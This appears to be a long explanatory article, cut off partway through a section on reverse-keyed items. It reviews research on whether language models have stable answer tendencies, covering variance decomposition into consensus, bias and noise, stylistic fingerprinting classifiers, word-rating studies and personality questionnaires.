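# Do language models of different size and origin have stable, measurable answer tendencies?

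## What is an answer tendency, and what would make it stable?

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word; a program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. People who use several of these models often describe one as cautious, another as left-leaning and another as agreeable. Researchers make similar claims in psychological terms. *Humanizing LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of psychological tests on language models, includes a "Psychological ID" for each of several model families. Alibaba's Qwen scores very high on conscientiousness, while Anthropic's Claude scores high on extraversion and has a raised score for Machiavellianism, a manipulative attitude. The survey also reports that results vary significantly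 across tasks and settings, so it is not obvious what a Psychological ID describes.

An *answer tendency* is a regularity in how a model answers a kind of question, beyond what chance or the question itself explains. An *item* is one question, statement, word or choice that a researcher gives a model, and a model's tendencies over a set of items make up its *response profile*. Any competent model will rate "funeral" as sadder than "picnic" because of what the words mean, so that rating doesn't distinguish one model from another. A model does have a tendency if it rates nearly every word as a little sadder than other models do, or if its ratings differ from theirs only for "funeral".

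Talk of a language model's character conflates at least four claims: that an observer can tell models apart, that the models give different answers, that the difference is stable, and that it predicts what they do in other tasks. Each claim can be true while the next is false. For example, two models might give the same answers in recognisably different prose, and a model might favour the same answers on a questionnaire every day for a year without showing that tendency in the emails it drafts.

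### Base models, post-training, scale and lineage

Developers build a model in stages, and any stage could be the source of a tendency. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, describes four. In the first, pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, largely from the web, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. This produces a *base model*, which can continue text but has not been trained as an assistant. The other three stages, together called *post-training*, turn the base model into an assistant. In these, the developer trains it on example instructions with responses (supervised fine-tuning), on pairs of responses in which one is preferred, and on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

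*Scale* means size in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Some networks use only a fraction of their parameters for any one word, so their size can mean either the total or the active count. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) compared ten models, including a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active at a time. Some studies instead order models by benchmark scores, which measure *capability*. A small recent model can be more capable than a large old one.

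A model's *lineage* is its base model, its maker, and any model whose outputs it learned from. The Olmo 3 family from the Allen Institute for AI is a useful example because its developers published every stage of its development. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two base models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The developers turned these into Think models, which write out reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly. At 7 billion parameters, they also made RL-Zero models, which are trained directly on rewards, without example answers or preference pairs. The small and large Think models differ mainly in scale, while Think and Instruct models of the same size share a base model and differ in post-training. Two commercial models from different makers usually differ in lineage, scale and post-training at once, and outsiders do not know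 the details of how closed models are trained.

A model's name also may not reveal which other models it learned from. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which follows thirteen 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute, reports that the Instruct model starts from an early stage of Think and then trains on about 2.2 million examples, some of them generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examined two small mathematics models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and twelve more models that various groups had trained from those two. On both sets of test prompts, the responses of all fourteen were more similar to DeepSeek-R1's than those of their original base models were. This finding concerns overall similarity, so it doesn't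 show which particular tendencies the models acquired from DeepSeek-R1. It does mean that researchers who group models by maker may group them wrongly. Ogawa (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, adds that the recorded ancestry of fine-tuned models rests on self-reports that nobody can verify, so these records are not reliable either.

### Why one model gives different answers

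A model's output is a set of probabilities, and the answer a user sees is one draw from it. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for", after which their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A *run* here is one fresh administration of an item, with no memory of earlier ones. Suppose a model is asked to rate its agreement with a statement from 1 to 5, and its probabilities are 60% for 4, 30% for 3 and 10% for 5. Over many runs, its answers average 3.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) notes that people, unlike models, cannot completely forget their previous thoughts, so a psychologist never gets truly independent repetitions from one person.

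A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable word. Many studies use this setting to remove variation, but it also hides how probable the other answers were. Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022), in *Who is GPT-3?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3 for its age. At temperature 0 it answered 33, while at temperature 1 a hundred answers ranged from 13 to 75 and averaged under 26. In the rating example above, a model with 60% on the answer 4 and a model with 99% on it would look identical at temperature 0. Outputs can also vary from call to call at this setting, and Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, lists rounding differences in the arithmetic, changes in the provider's infrastructure and unannounced model updates as reasons.

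### Splitting an answer into parts

Two models, A and B, rate their agreement with the same four statements from 1 to 5. Model A averages 3.5 and model B averages 2.5. It is tempting to stop there and call A the more agreeable. The individual answers tell a different story, and a standard statistical model shows how to read them. Kriegmair and Wulff applied it to ten models' ratings of more than 100,000 words; in slightly different letters, it says that the answer to item $i$ from model $j$ on run $k$ is a sum of five parts:

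$$y_{ijk} = \mu + c_i + b_j + d_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the grand mean, the average of all answers. The *consensus* $c_i$ is the part of an answer that all models share because of the item. The *response bias* $b_j$ is the model's tendency to answer toward one end of the scale regardless of the item. The *model-by-item effect* $d_{ij}$ is the model's repeatable deviation on a particular item that remains after subtracting the consensus and response bias. The rest, $e_{ijk}$, is noise, which changes from run to run. Statisticians call this kind of statistical model *crossed* because every respondent answers every item.

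| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A answers | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Model B answers | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Item average | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Consensus | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Left over for A | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Left over for B | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The grand mean is 3, so A's offset is +0.5 and B's is −0.5. An item's consensus is its average answer minus the grand mean. For item one, adding the grand mean, consensus and offset predicts 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4 for A and 3 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 3 for B, which match their answers. The predictions for item two are also correct, so all the unexplained variation is in items three and four. For both of those items, the sum again predicts 4 for A and 3 for B, but A answered 5 and B answered 2 on item three, and A answered 3 and B answered 4 on item four.

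If a model C that answers 3, 1, 4, 2 replaces B, the comparison of averages is unchanged, because C's average is also 2.5. But C is one point below A on every item, so a uniform shift explains their whole difference, while A and B also differ in which statements they agree with more. The averages cannot distinguish these two cases, and they leave out the larger part of the difference between A and B. For A and B, the total squared deviation from the grand mean is 12, of which the items account for 6, the offsets for 2 and the remainder for 4.

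The offset is also ambiguous. If agreement with each of the four statements indicates more caution, then +0.5 could mean that A is more cautious or that A agrees more readily with any statement. Separating the two requires *reverse-keyed items*, on which agreement indicates less of what the questionnaire measures. With only two models, the remainders are always equal in size and opposite in sign, so the table cannot show which model is unusual. Adding models helps, but the consensus still depends on which models are in the panel. If eight out of ten models shared a lineage, that family's tendencies would dominate the consensus and the other two models would appear unusual.

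All of this requires every model to answer every item. Suppose A had answered only items one and three, and B only items two and four. A would average 4.5 and B 2.5, a gap of two points. If they had swapped items, both would average 2.5. Wang gives the example of two exam candidates, one scoring 50% on this year's paper and the other 60% on last year's. Last year's paper may simply have been easier, so the ten-point gap means less than it would if both had taken the same paper. Shared items matter even more for the model-by-item effect, because without them there is no consensus for a model to depart from. Refusals can undermine the design even when every model is given every item. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, a study of what models prefer, Hung (2026) put every item to eight models but had to leave three, including Claude, out of the main analysis because too many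 of their responses could not be scored, so the consensus reflects only the other five.

Each model in the worked example answered each item only once, so the +1 on item three may be a lasting departure or may be chance. An introductory text from the University of Sheffield describes the same problem in ordinary two-factor experiments. When the experiment runs only once, the analysis cannot separate the interaction from the residual. Adding more factors does not help. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) crossed persons, models, templates, formats and views, which yields 31 separate effects, but with one observation per combination, the interaction of all five factors still could not be told from error.

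Repeated runs break the tie. Suppose A answers item three five more times. If the answers are 5, 5, 4, 5 and 5, the departure is probably real; if they are 4, 3, 5, 4 and 4, their average is the predicted 4 and the first answer was luck. In general, if $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the model-by-item effects and $\sigma_e^2$ that of the noise, the remainders after averaging $K$ runs have a variance of roughly

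$$\sigma_d^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{K}$$

A single run gives only the sum of $\sigma_d^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. With two or more runs, the variance among a model's answers to the same item gives $\sigma_e^2$, and subtracting that from the sum gives $\sigma_d^2$. The noise can be large. When Wang compared pairs of models on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, the error from re-answering the questions was typically more than twice the error from the choice of questions.

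### Four kinds of stability

A model-by-item effect that persists across repeated runs is stable in only one sense. Lin's classification, which adapts the traditional psychological one to language models, distinguishes several meanings of "stable".

Stability *across runs* is agreement between answers when the same item is given repeatedly with the same wording and settings. Psychologists call this test-retest reliability, and it is the easiest kind to check. Stability *across formats* is agreement between answers when the *prompt format* changes but the meaning of the item doesn't. Prompt format includes the wording, the order and labels of the options, the answer scale and the surrounding instructions. Lin argues that if a switch from "(A), (B)" to "1., 2." changes the answers, the instrument is measuring features of the prompt. Checking stability across formats also takes repeated runs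 because, as *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) observes, with one sample per prompt any difference between two prompts could equally come from the sampling.

Stability *across items* is agreement between different questions that are supposed to measure the same *trait*, the disposition an instrument is meant to capture, such as agreeableness or appetite for risk. A model that endorses both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert" lacks this stability, even if it gives the same answers every time. Very high agreement can also mislead. Lin warns that a model may be keeping its answers consistent with each other instead of responding to each item separately, which is a good reason to start a fresh run for each item. Stability *across versions* is whether a tendency persists when the maker updates the model. It has no counterpart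 in testing people, and a published profile of a commercial model can go out of date without any announcement.

The first three are forms of *reliability*, which is how far a measurement agrees with itself. *Validity* is separate, and is how far the measurement captures what it is meant to capture. Usage varies in this literature. Dong and colleagues call agreement between reworded prompts "consistency" and reserve "stability" for the effects of changing the temperature or training the model further.

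Hung's study shows how much stability across repeated runs can differ from stability across question formats. Its fifteen items were outcomes bearing on a model's welfare, such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations. The study put each item to each model in five question formats, five times per format. Using several formats makes it possible to split the model-by-item effect into a part that recurs in every format and a part that appears only in some. For the five models left in the analysis, the recurring part made up 12.4% of the two combined and the format-bound part 87.6%. In simulated data with no format effect, the format-bound share stayed below 36.5% in 95% of cases. A researcher who repeated only one of the five formats could not have detected this dependence on format. Rewording alone would probably produce a smaller format-bound share, since the formats included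 a choice between two described states and a request for a rate of exchange between outcomes, which arguably call for different judgements. Five models is also a small sample. Still, an effect this large makes stability across runs, on its own, weak support for any claim about a model's preferences.

### From questionnaires to audits

Researchers first studied this question with questionnaires written for people. In *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022) gave fifty statements to GPT-2, GPT-3 and other models, and used a second model to turn the free-text responses into scores on the Big Five, the five personality factors most common in psychology. *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) turned Big Five items into multiple-choice questions and called the result the Machine Personality Inventory. Miotto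 and colleagues gave GPT-3 a sixty-item personality questionnaire and a values scale, and collected an unusually large number of responses, a hundred per item at every temperature above zero. But they tested only GPT-3, so they had no consensus across models to subtract from its scores. Its 3.75 out of 5 for honesty and humility might have been specific to GPT-3 or common to any model trained on the same web text.

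Karra and colleagues suggested using a friendly model for customer service and a more formal one for professional training. That advice assumes that a model's questionnaire scores predict how it will behave in conversations with customers. Auditors must decide how many times to ask a question before they report what a model does. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, uses a decomposition of this kind to work out whether an audit needs more runs, more models or both. Developers' commitments also depend on such measurements. Hung cites Anthropic's November 2025 promise to question each model about its retirement beforehand and publish the answers.

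Combining models is where the arithmetic bites hardest. Suppose someone wants the consensus answer to an item and averages over $M$ models with $K$ runs each. The error that remains has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma_d^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{MK}$$

If a model's departure from the consensus and its run-to-run noise each have a variance of 1, asking one model a hundred times leaves an error variance of 1.01, while asking ten models once each leaves 0.2. Extra runs of one model reduce its noise but not its departure from the consensus. The calculation assumes that the ten models depart from the consensus independently, and models with a common ancestor may not. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 38 models and found that the diversity of their responses predicted how correlated their failures were, so ten closely related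 models may not give a much better estimate than one.

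## Do models differ in what they answer, or only in how they write?

The best-supported claim about models' characters is that an observer can tell models apart. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. They sent the same prompts to several models and collected 11,000 responses from each. They trained a classifier, itself a fine-tuned language model, on 10,000 of each model's responses to identify the source of a text from its first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), then tested it on the remaining 1,000. If all the models wrote alike, the classifier would do no better than chance.

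The classifier named the right model 97.1% of the time when choosing among five chat models, against 20% by chance. The researchers queried the five, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, between November 2024 and February 2025, so all are now several generations old. Accuracy was 96.3% with four open assistants of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, and 87.3% with the base models behind them, against 25% by chance. The base models continued passages of web text instead of answering users, so the gap between 96.3% and 87.3% doesn't measure the effect of post-training. Models do seem to be recognisable in some cases without any post-training.

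The classifier was much worse at telling apart models of different sizes than models from different makers. Given four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, it identified the right one 59.8% of the time, where chance is 25%. It distinguished the 14-billion and 32-billion versions only 63.1% of the time, where chance is 50%, but the 14-billion and 72-billion versions 85.5% of the time. Post-training made a bigger difference than any of these changes in size. The classifier distinguished the 7-billion base model from its assistant version 96.8% of the time.

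The results also held when the prompts changed. A classifier trained on one collection of prompts and tested on another, including real user conversations, scored between 88.3% and 99.1% on the four open assistants. In the published version of the paper, Sun and colleagues add a test with ten models at once, where accuracy was 92.2%.

### Which parts of a text identify its source

A classifier that is right 97% of the time could be using anything from bullet points to opinions. Sun and colleagues therefore altered the texts in various ways, and trained and tested classifiers on the altered versions.

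| What the classifier received | Five chat models (chance 20%) | Four open assistants (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Responses limited to 100 words by the prompt | – | 93.0% |
| Responses in plain text, at the prompt's request | – | 91.4% |
| Words only, without punctuation or layout | 95.1% | 93.8% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% |
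| Layout only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| Paraphrases by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Translations into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% | 57.5% |

The first controls concern the most visible features of style. A classifier can identify a chat model about three times in four from headings, lists and bold type alone. Yet asking the models for short answers or plain text lowers accuracy by only a few points, because other cues remain. Accuracy also stays close to 89% when the words are shuffled, which destroys every sentence but keeps the vocabulary. Much of that vocabulary clearly reflects style. ChatGPT's most distinctive phrases included "certainly", "such as" and "overall", and Claude's included "according to" and "based on". But vocabulary also reflects content, since a model that recommends a different medicine will use a different word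 for it.

Rewriting the responses is the control that comes closest to separating content from style. The researchers had GPT-4o mini paraphrase, translate or summarise each response, which should replace the original model's phrasing with its own. Accuracy in identifying the original model stayed above 91% after paraphrase and translation, and they conclude that meaning matters more than exact word choice. That seems too strong, because a paraphrase preserves the order of the points, the number of examples and the amount of detail, and two models can differ in all of these while giving the same advice. A summary removes more of this, and accuracy then falls to 58.1%. That is still nearly three times chance, so some difference in content probably remains, but the models may just mention different points without disagreeing about any of them.

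One of the study's examples shows how hard it is to separate what a model answers from how it writes. A user wants a substitute for Brie in a dish of beef and apple. ChatGPT suggests Camembert, Taleggio, Fontina, goat cheese and Havarti. A second model also lists Camembert, Taleggio and goat cheese, but its other four suggestions are feta, blue cheese, mascarpone and ricotta. The two models seem to differ in what they answer, but ChatGPT's own suggestions change to just Camembert and triple cream cheese when the prompt also asks for plain text. The example has only one response per condition, so we can't tell whether the instruction changed the advice or whether ChatGPT's list varies that much from run to run.

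Another control tested whether the classifier was picking up the sampling settings, and it was doing so only faintly, if at all. On responses that a single Llama model had produced under different sampling methods, the classifier told pairs of methods apart with 50.0% to 59.6% accuracy, where chance is 50%. With five temperatures, its accuracy was 37.9%, where chance is 20%. The recognisable pattern therefore comes mostly from the model. Temperature can still greatly affect a measurement of answer tendencies, but a classifier that sees one response at a time is unlikely to detect that effect.

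The experiment on synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote, shows where some of these habits come from. The researchers fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance. They also trained two copies of a single base model, Qwen2.5 7B, one on responses from Llama's assistant and the other on responses from Gemma's. A classifier distinguished these copies 98.9% of the time. A short course of fine-tuning can thus nearly erase a recognisable difference between two base models or create one between copies of the same model. The experiment does not show whether the copies also acquired their teachers' opinions, because the researchers did not ask the copies for opinions.

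### Newer models, and less room to write

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test on newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. With one model from each of eight families, the classifier was right 81.4% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. Sun and colleagues reported a higher figure, but they fine-tuned a large model on 10,000 responses per source. This study fitted a simple statistical classifier to about 640, and the classifier had eight candidates to choose from. The lower accuracy therefore doesn't mean that models have grown more alike.

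It also used harsher controls. The researchers had a model paraphrase every response in full, then trimmed words from the beginning and end and removed layout, capitals and punctuation. Accuracy fell much more than it had with paraphrase alone in the earlier study, which suggests that a good part of the recognisable signal is superficial. It was still 55.9%, more than four times chance.

One of their methods is much like subtracting the consensus from a table of ratings. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an *embedding*), averaged these over all eight models' responses to the same prompt, and subtracted that average. The classifier's accuracy on the original responses rose from 66.0% to 83.8%. The gain was often larger when the classifier was trained on one language and tested on another. From English to Chinese, for instance, accuracy rose from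 40.2% to 59.1%, whereas features based on grammar and vocabulary gave only 16.8%, a little above chance. A pattern that carries over from English to Chinese can't consist entirely of favourite English words, but it may still consist of habits such as answering at length or adding a caveat.

How recognisable a model was also depended on the task. On one set of prompts, the classifier correctly identified the model behind 95.3% of responses that argued a case or gave advice and 87.8% of creative ones, but 35.9% of those that rewrote a given text and 39.4% of those that combined given sources. Modarres and colleagues attribute the drop to the prompts, which leave less freedom in content and structure. A multiple-choice question leaves even less freedom, so high accuracy on essays is little guide to how much models differ when each must pick an option from A to D.

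### Why a recognisable model need not have an answer tendency

Suppose two models, A and B, receive the same question, and a guesser who knows both models perfectly sees one response, equally likely to come from either. The guesser's best possible accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_A, P_B)$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the two models' probabilities over complete responses. TV, the *total variation distance*, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the models give to any set of responses. It is 0 if the models are identical and 1 if they never produce the same response.

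Suppose models A and B are asked whether to approve a loan, and both say yes in 70% of runs. If A always begins with "Certainly" and B never does, the distance is 1 and the guesser is always right, although an applicant would have the same chance of approval with either model. Now suppose both models answer only yes or no, and B's approval rate falls to 40%. The distance drops to 0.3 and the guesser is right only 65% of the time, even though the applicant's chance of approval now depends on which model is used.

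More generally, extracting the answer from a response discards information, which can never increase the total variation distance. The distance between two models' complete responses is therefore an upper bound on the distance between their answers, but it sets no lower bound. If the best possible classifier did no better than chance, the models could not differ in their answers to those prompts. An accuracy of 97.1%, however, is compatible with any amount of difference, including none.

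Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found that base models trained from scratch on identical data still produce distinguishable text. Three models with a billion parameters each differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the training text. A classifier identified which model had written a text 46.1% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. Accuracy was 39.9% when only the starting values differed, and 55.6% for three models of different sizes (0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters).

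The billion-parameter models had nearly identical benchmark scores, and the classifier needed a million texts from each to reach these figures. Much of the signal was in how often particular words or word fragments appeared. Counting them alone gave 44.5% for the three seeds. One of these models may answer slightly more cautiously than the others, but a small shift in word frequencies is not evidence of that.

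Shopping advice is the clearest case of systems being recognisable by how they write rather than what they recommend. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (Żatuchin, 2026) analysed answers to questions about gifts, companies and product categories from five commercial systems, collected between December 2025 and February 2026. A classifier given the first 800 characters of a single answer identified the system 97.8% of the time. Accuracy was still 97.7% after every known brand name and every capitalised word was masked, so the classifier hardly relied on which brands a system recommended. Using only 24 statistics, nearly all about layout and punctuation, gave 95.8% accuracy.

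The recommendations followed no such constant pattern. Google's Gemini 3 Flash named more brands per answer than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 when asked about gifts (an average of 8.4 versus 0.9), but fewer when asked about product categories (3.0 versus 3.9). Żatuchin also trained a classifier on summaries of each system's recommendations in the product-category questions, and it assigned all 22 gift summaries to the wrong system. The two systems could still be identified from single responses across the same change of subject, with 89.9% accuracy.

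Żatuchin, who lists an affiliation with the company Rankfor.AI, describes the data's serious flaws in detail. A length limit cut off 83.1% of Gemini's product-category answers in mid-sentence, although the reversal also appears among the answers that finished. The two sets of questions came from different collection scripts. The brand-counting software missed more than half of the brands in a sample of GPT-5.2's gift answers, but correcting for this doesn't change which system named more. The study supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a difference between models on one kind of question can reverse on another while their prose remains just as recognisable.

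Models don't necessarily stay recognisable either. In one arm of the same study, which used web search and a different script, the classifier attributed none of Grok's 120 answers to Grok, though a change of model version may be part of the reason. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of methods for identifying models, warns in its account of statistical fingerprints that attribution is sensitive to the prompt, the surrounding context and the sampling settings.

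Some studies find differences between models even when prose style plays little or no part, by using many outputs from each model. In the loan example, the guesser was right 65% of the time after seeing one decision. After seeing a hundred decisions by the same model, the guesser would almost never be wrong, because one model would approve about 70 loans and the other about 40. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the same principle to identify models from their distributions of single-token outputs, and *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) does so from sequences of integers. A preference for some integers over others is an answer tendency, but it is very different from caution or agreeableness.

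Models also differ in which topics they write about, a difference in content that comes closer to what people mean by character. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) gave models almost no prompt and sorted what they wrote by topic. Within literature, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote mostly about creative writing and produced almost no fantasy or science fiction, while the Llama family wrote a good deal of fantasy. Within education, the Qwen family concentrated on multiple-choice exam questions, possibly because its training data contained many. But the topics a model writes about without being asked a question may have little to do with how it answers one.

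### Ten models rate 100,000 words

Researchers can test whether models differ in their answers by removing the prose and keeping only the answers. Kriegmair and Wulff did this in *Machine individuality*, the study whose equation splits an answer into consensus, response bias, model-by-item effect and noise. Ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) rated more than 100,000 English words on fourteen scales that psychologists had already used with people. The scales covered how positive or negative a word is (*valence*), how exciting, concrete, funny or social it is, how strongly people experience it through each of five senses, how early they learn it (in two versions), how closely it relates to morality, and how masculine or feminine it seems. Each model rated each word five times per scale, in separate runs at temperature 1. This produced 74.9 million usable ratings, each consisting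 only of a number.

Kriegmair and Wulff fitted the equation to each scale separately. On average, consensus, meaning the models' shared ratings of each word, accounted for 32.1% of the variance in ratings. Model-by-item effects, which are differences between models on particular words, accounted for about half as much, 16.9%. The other 51% came from response bias and noise, which are unrelated to the particular word being rated.

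The averages hide large differences between scales. Model-by-item effects accounted for only 4.8% of the variance in valence but 34.0% in gender association. This is probably because nearly any text that mentions funerals indicates that they are sad, while few indicate whether a lamp is masculine or feminine, so models have more room to differ on gender. No single figure therefore describes how much language models differ from one another, and a researcher who tested only valence would have found the ten models nearly identical.

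Kriegmair and Wulff used simulations to check whether the 16.9% could be an artefact, and the real effects robustly exceeded the simulated ones. With five ratings per word, a model's average will depart from the prediction by chance, and an imperfect statistical method might count some of that variation as a repeatable effect. They therefore simulated ratings without any model-by-item effects, so that any such effect found in them had to be spurious. They drew a new consensus for each word and a new response bias for each model, with the same variances as in the real data, added noise, and fitted the full equation to the result. They did this 100 times for each scale.

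This rules out run-to-run noise as the explanation, but it doesn't show that the effect is large. The method uses five ratings for each of about a million model-word pairs, so it can estimate the noise very precisely and even a tiny real effect would stand out. The simulation also assumes the equation is complete, so the simulated data lack anything the equation leaves out.

The second test is whether a model's departures from the other models are related across scales. A model departs from the others when, for example, it rates a word as more masculine than they do. Kriegmair and Wulff used a regression to predict a model's departures for each word on one scale from its departures on thirteen others, and checked the predictions on words the regression had not used. They then made the same predictions from the other models' departures on those thirteen scales. A model's own departures explained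 between 1.74 and 3.43 times as much of the variance as the other models' did. If a model's departures on different scales were unrelated, the ratio should have been close to 1.

However, the ratio is relative. A value of 2 could mean that a model's own departures explain 40% of the variance where other models' explain 20%, or 2% where others explain 1%. The test establishes that each model's departures form a pattern particular to that model, but the ratio alone doesn't show how strong the pattern is.

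### What else could produce a model-by-item effect

The most obvious rival explanation is prompt wording. According to the paper's appendix, each scale had one prompt template, except valence, which combined two questions about how positive and how negative a word is. All five runs used the same wording. If a model responds oddly to a phrase in combination with certain words, it will do so in every run, and this will appear in the equation as a model-by-item effect.

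Several of the templates allow such reactions. The arousal prompt asks for a rating from 1 (excited) to 9 (calm), the opposite of what many readers would expect. A model that reversed this scale for some words would show large, repeatable departures on them. The morality prompt asks for agreement that the word relates to morality, rules or anything else that "governs my behavior". One model might answer as an imaginary human volunteer and another as an AI system, and their ratings of "password" could differ for that reason alone.

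The test across scales partly guards against effects of prompt wording, because a quirk in the arousal prompt wouldn't help to predict departures on concreteness. It is weaker for the five sensory scales, whose prompts differ only in the name of the sense, so a reaction to their shared wording could recur on all five. Hung found that most of the model-by-item effect depended on the question format, so the problem is worth taking seriously, although rewording alone would probably matter less. A direct check would be to write three or four versions of every prompt and measure how much of the 16.9% recurs in all of them.

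Models may also differ in how widely they spread their ratings across the scale. In the equation, a model's response bias is the same for every word. Suppose the consensus ratings for three words are 2, 4 and 6, and one model rates them 1, 4 and 7. Its average matches the consensus, so it has no response bias, and it ranks the words in the same order, but its ratings are more spread out. The equation has no term for this, so the −1 and +1 count as model-by-item effects. Some of the 16.9% may therefore reflect a general habit of giving extreme or moderate ratings, which is a real answer tendency but has little to do with particular words. The simulation could not have detected this because its artificial models all used the scale in the same way.

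Vocabulary may also matter. A list of 100,000 English words includes many rare ones, and a model that mistakes a rare fabric for a disease will differ from the others on valence, touch and humour at once. Such errors would pass both of the study's tests, but they come from gaps in vocabulary and indicate little about a model's disposition. Reasoning settings also differed between models. The two GPT-OSS models could reason before giving a number, while Kriegmair and Wulff turned reasoning off in two Qwen models. Repeating the analysis on common words alone, with reasoning on and off, would show how much vocabulary and reasoning affect the results.

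None of these objections makes the effect disappear. Ten models gave repeatable ratings that differed from word to word in ways that neither noise nor a constant response bias can explain, and the ratings contained no prose for a classifier to recognise. These ratings are much better evidence of answer tendencies than a classifier's 97% accuracy on essays. The result may not extend to other instruments, since differences between models on personality questionnaires are mostly response bias. The consensus among models also doesn't establish which one is right, because models can share mistakes.

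Rating a word is also very different from making a decision. A model that rates "engineer" as more masculine than other models do might favour men when it ranks applicants for an engineering job, or its post-training might have taught it to ignore gender in that situation. Word ratings are useful here because they are simple, easy to repeat and free of prose. But they leave out nearly everything that shapes a real decision, such as competing considerations, a user's wishes and the consequences of a mistake.

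## Do personality questionnaires measure a trait or a habit of answering?

Most claims about a model's character come from personality questionnaires written for people, which ask how far a respondent agrees with statements such as "I am the life of the party". *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case for trusting these scores. It reports tests of 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, but the newest model tested was OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, so the results describe models several generations old.

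Each model answered two questionnaires on the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), one with 300 items and one with 44, as well as eleven other psychological tests. The researchers took the rating-scale option that the model gave the highest probability as its answer. They combined 50 short self-descriptions, on subjects like remodelling homes or a favourite holiday, with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the scale, which made 1,250 versions of every item. Each version included an instruction to answer in line with the description.

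They then treated one model's 1,250 sets of answers much as a psychologist would treat the answers of 1,250 people. Scores on the items for a trait should correlate with each other. *Cronbach's alpha* measures this, and approaches 1 when respondents who score high on one item also score high on the rest. A trait's scores on the long and short questionnaires should also correlate, and this correlation should exceed those with other traits by at least 0.40 on average. Finally, the scores should relate to other tests as they do in people. For example, high agreeableness should go with low aggression.

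For the larger post-trained models GPT-4o and Google's Flan-PaLM 540B, the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait correlated at 0.90 on average, compared with 0.59 for the smallest Llama 2-Chat model and about zero for the Llama 2 base models. Alpha for the base model PaLM 62B ranged from −0.55 to 0.67, while its post-trained counterpart averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. The published abstract limits the claim to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations". Cambridge Judge Business School's announcement, *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), was less cautious and called the method the first scientifically validated personality test framework for popular chatbots.

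But these results describe differences between 1,250 prompts to one model, whereas people who call Claude cautious or Qwen conscientious are comparing models. The study is good evidence that a large post-trained model can keep up a character supplied by the prompt, but much weaker evidence about the model's tendencies when the prompt supplies none. Alpha can only be calculated if the answers vary between prompts, so it would be undefined for a perfectly stable model that gave identical answers under all 1,250.

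### Agreeing with opposite statements

A high score may also reflect a habit of agreeing, which is why many questionnaires include reverse-keyed items. On an extraversion scale, "I prefer to be alone" might balance "I love large parties". On a scale of 1 to 5, psychologists subtract each reverse-keyed answer from 6 before averaging, so a 2 becomes a 4. An extravert and someone who agrees with everything then get different scores.

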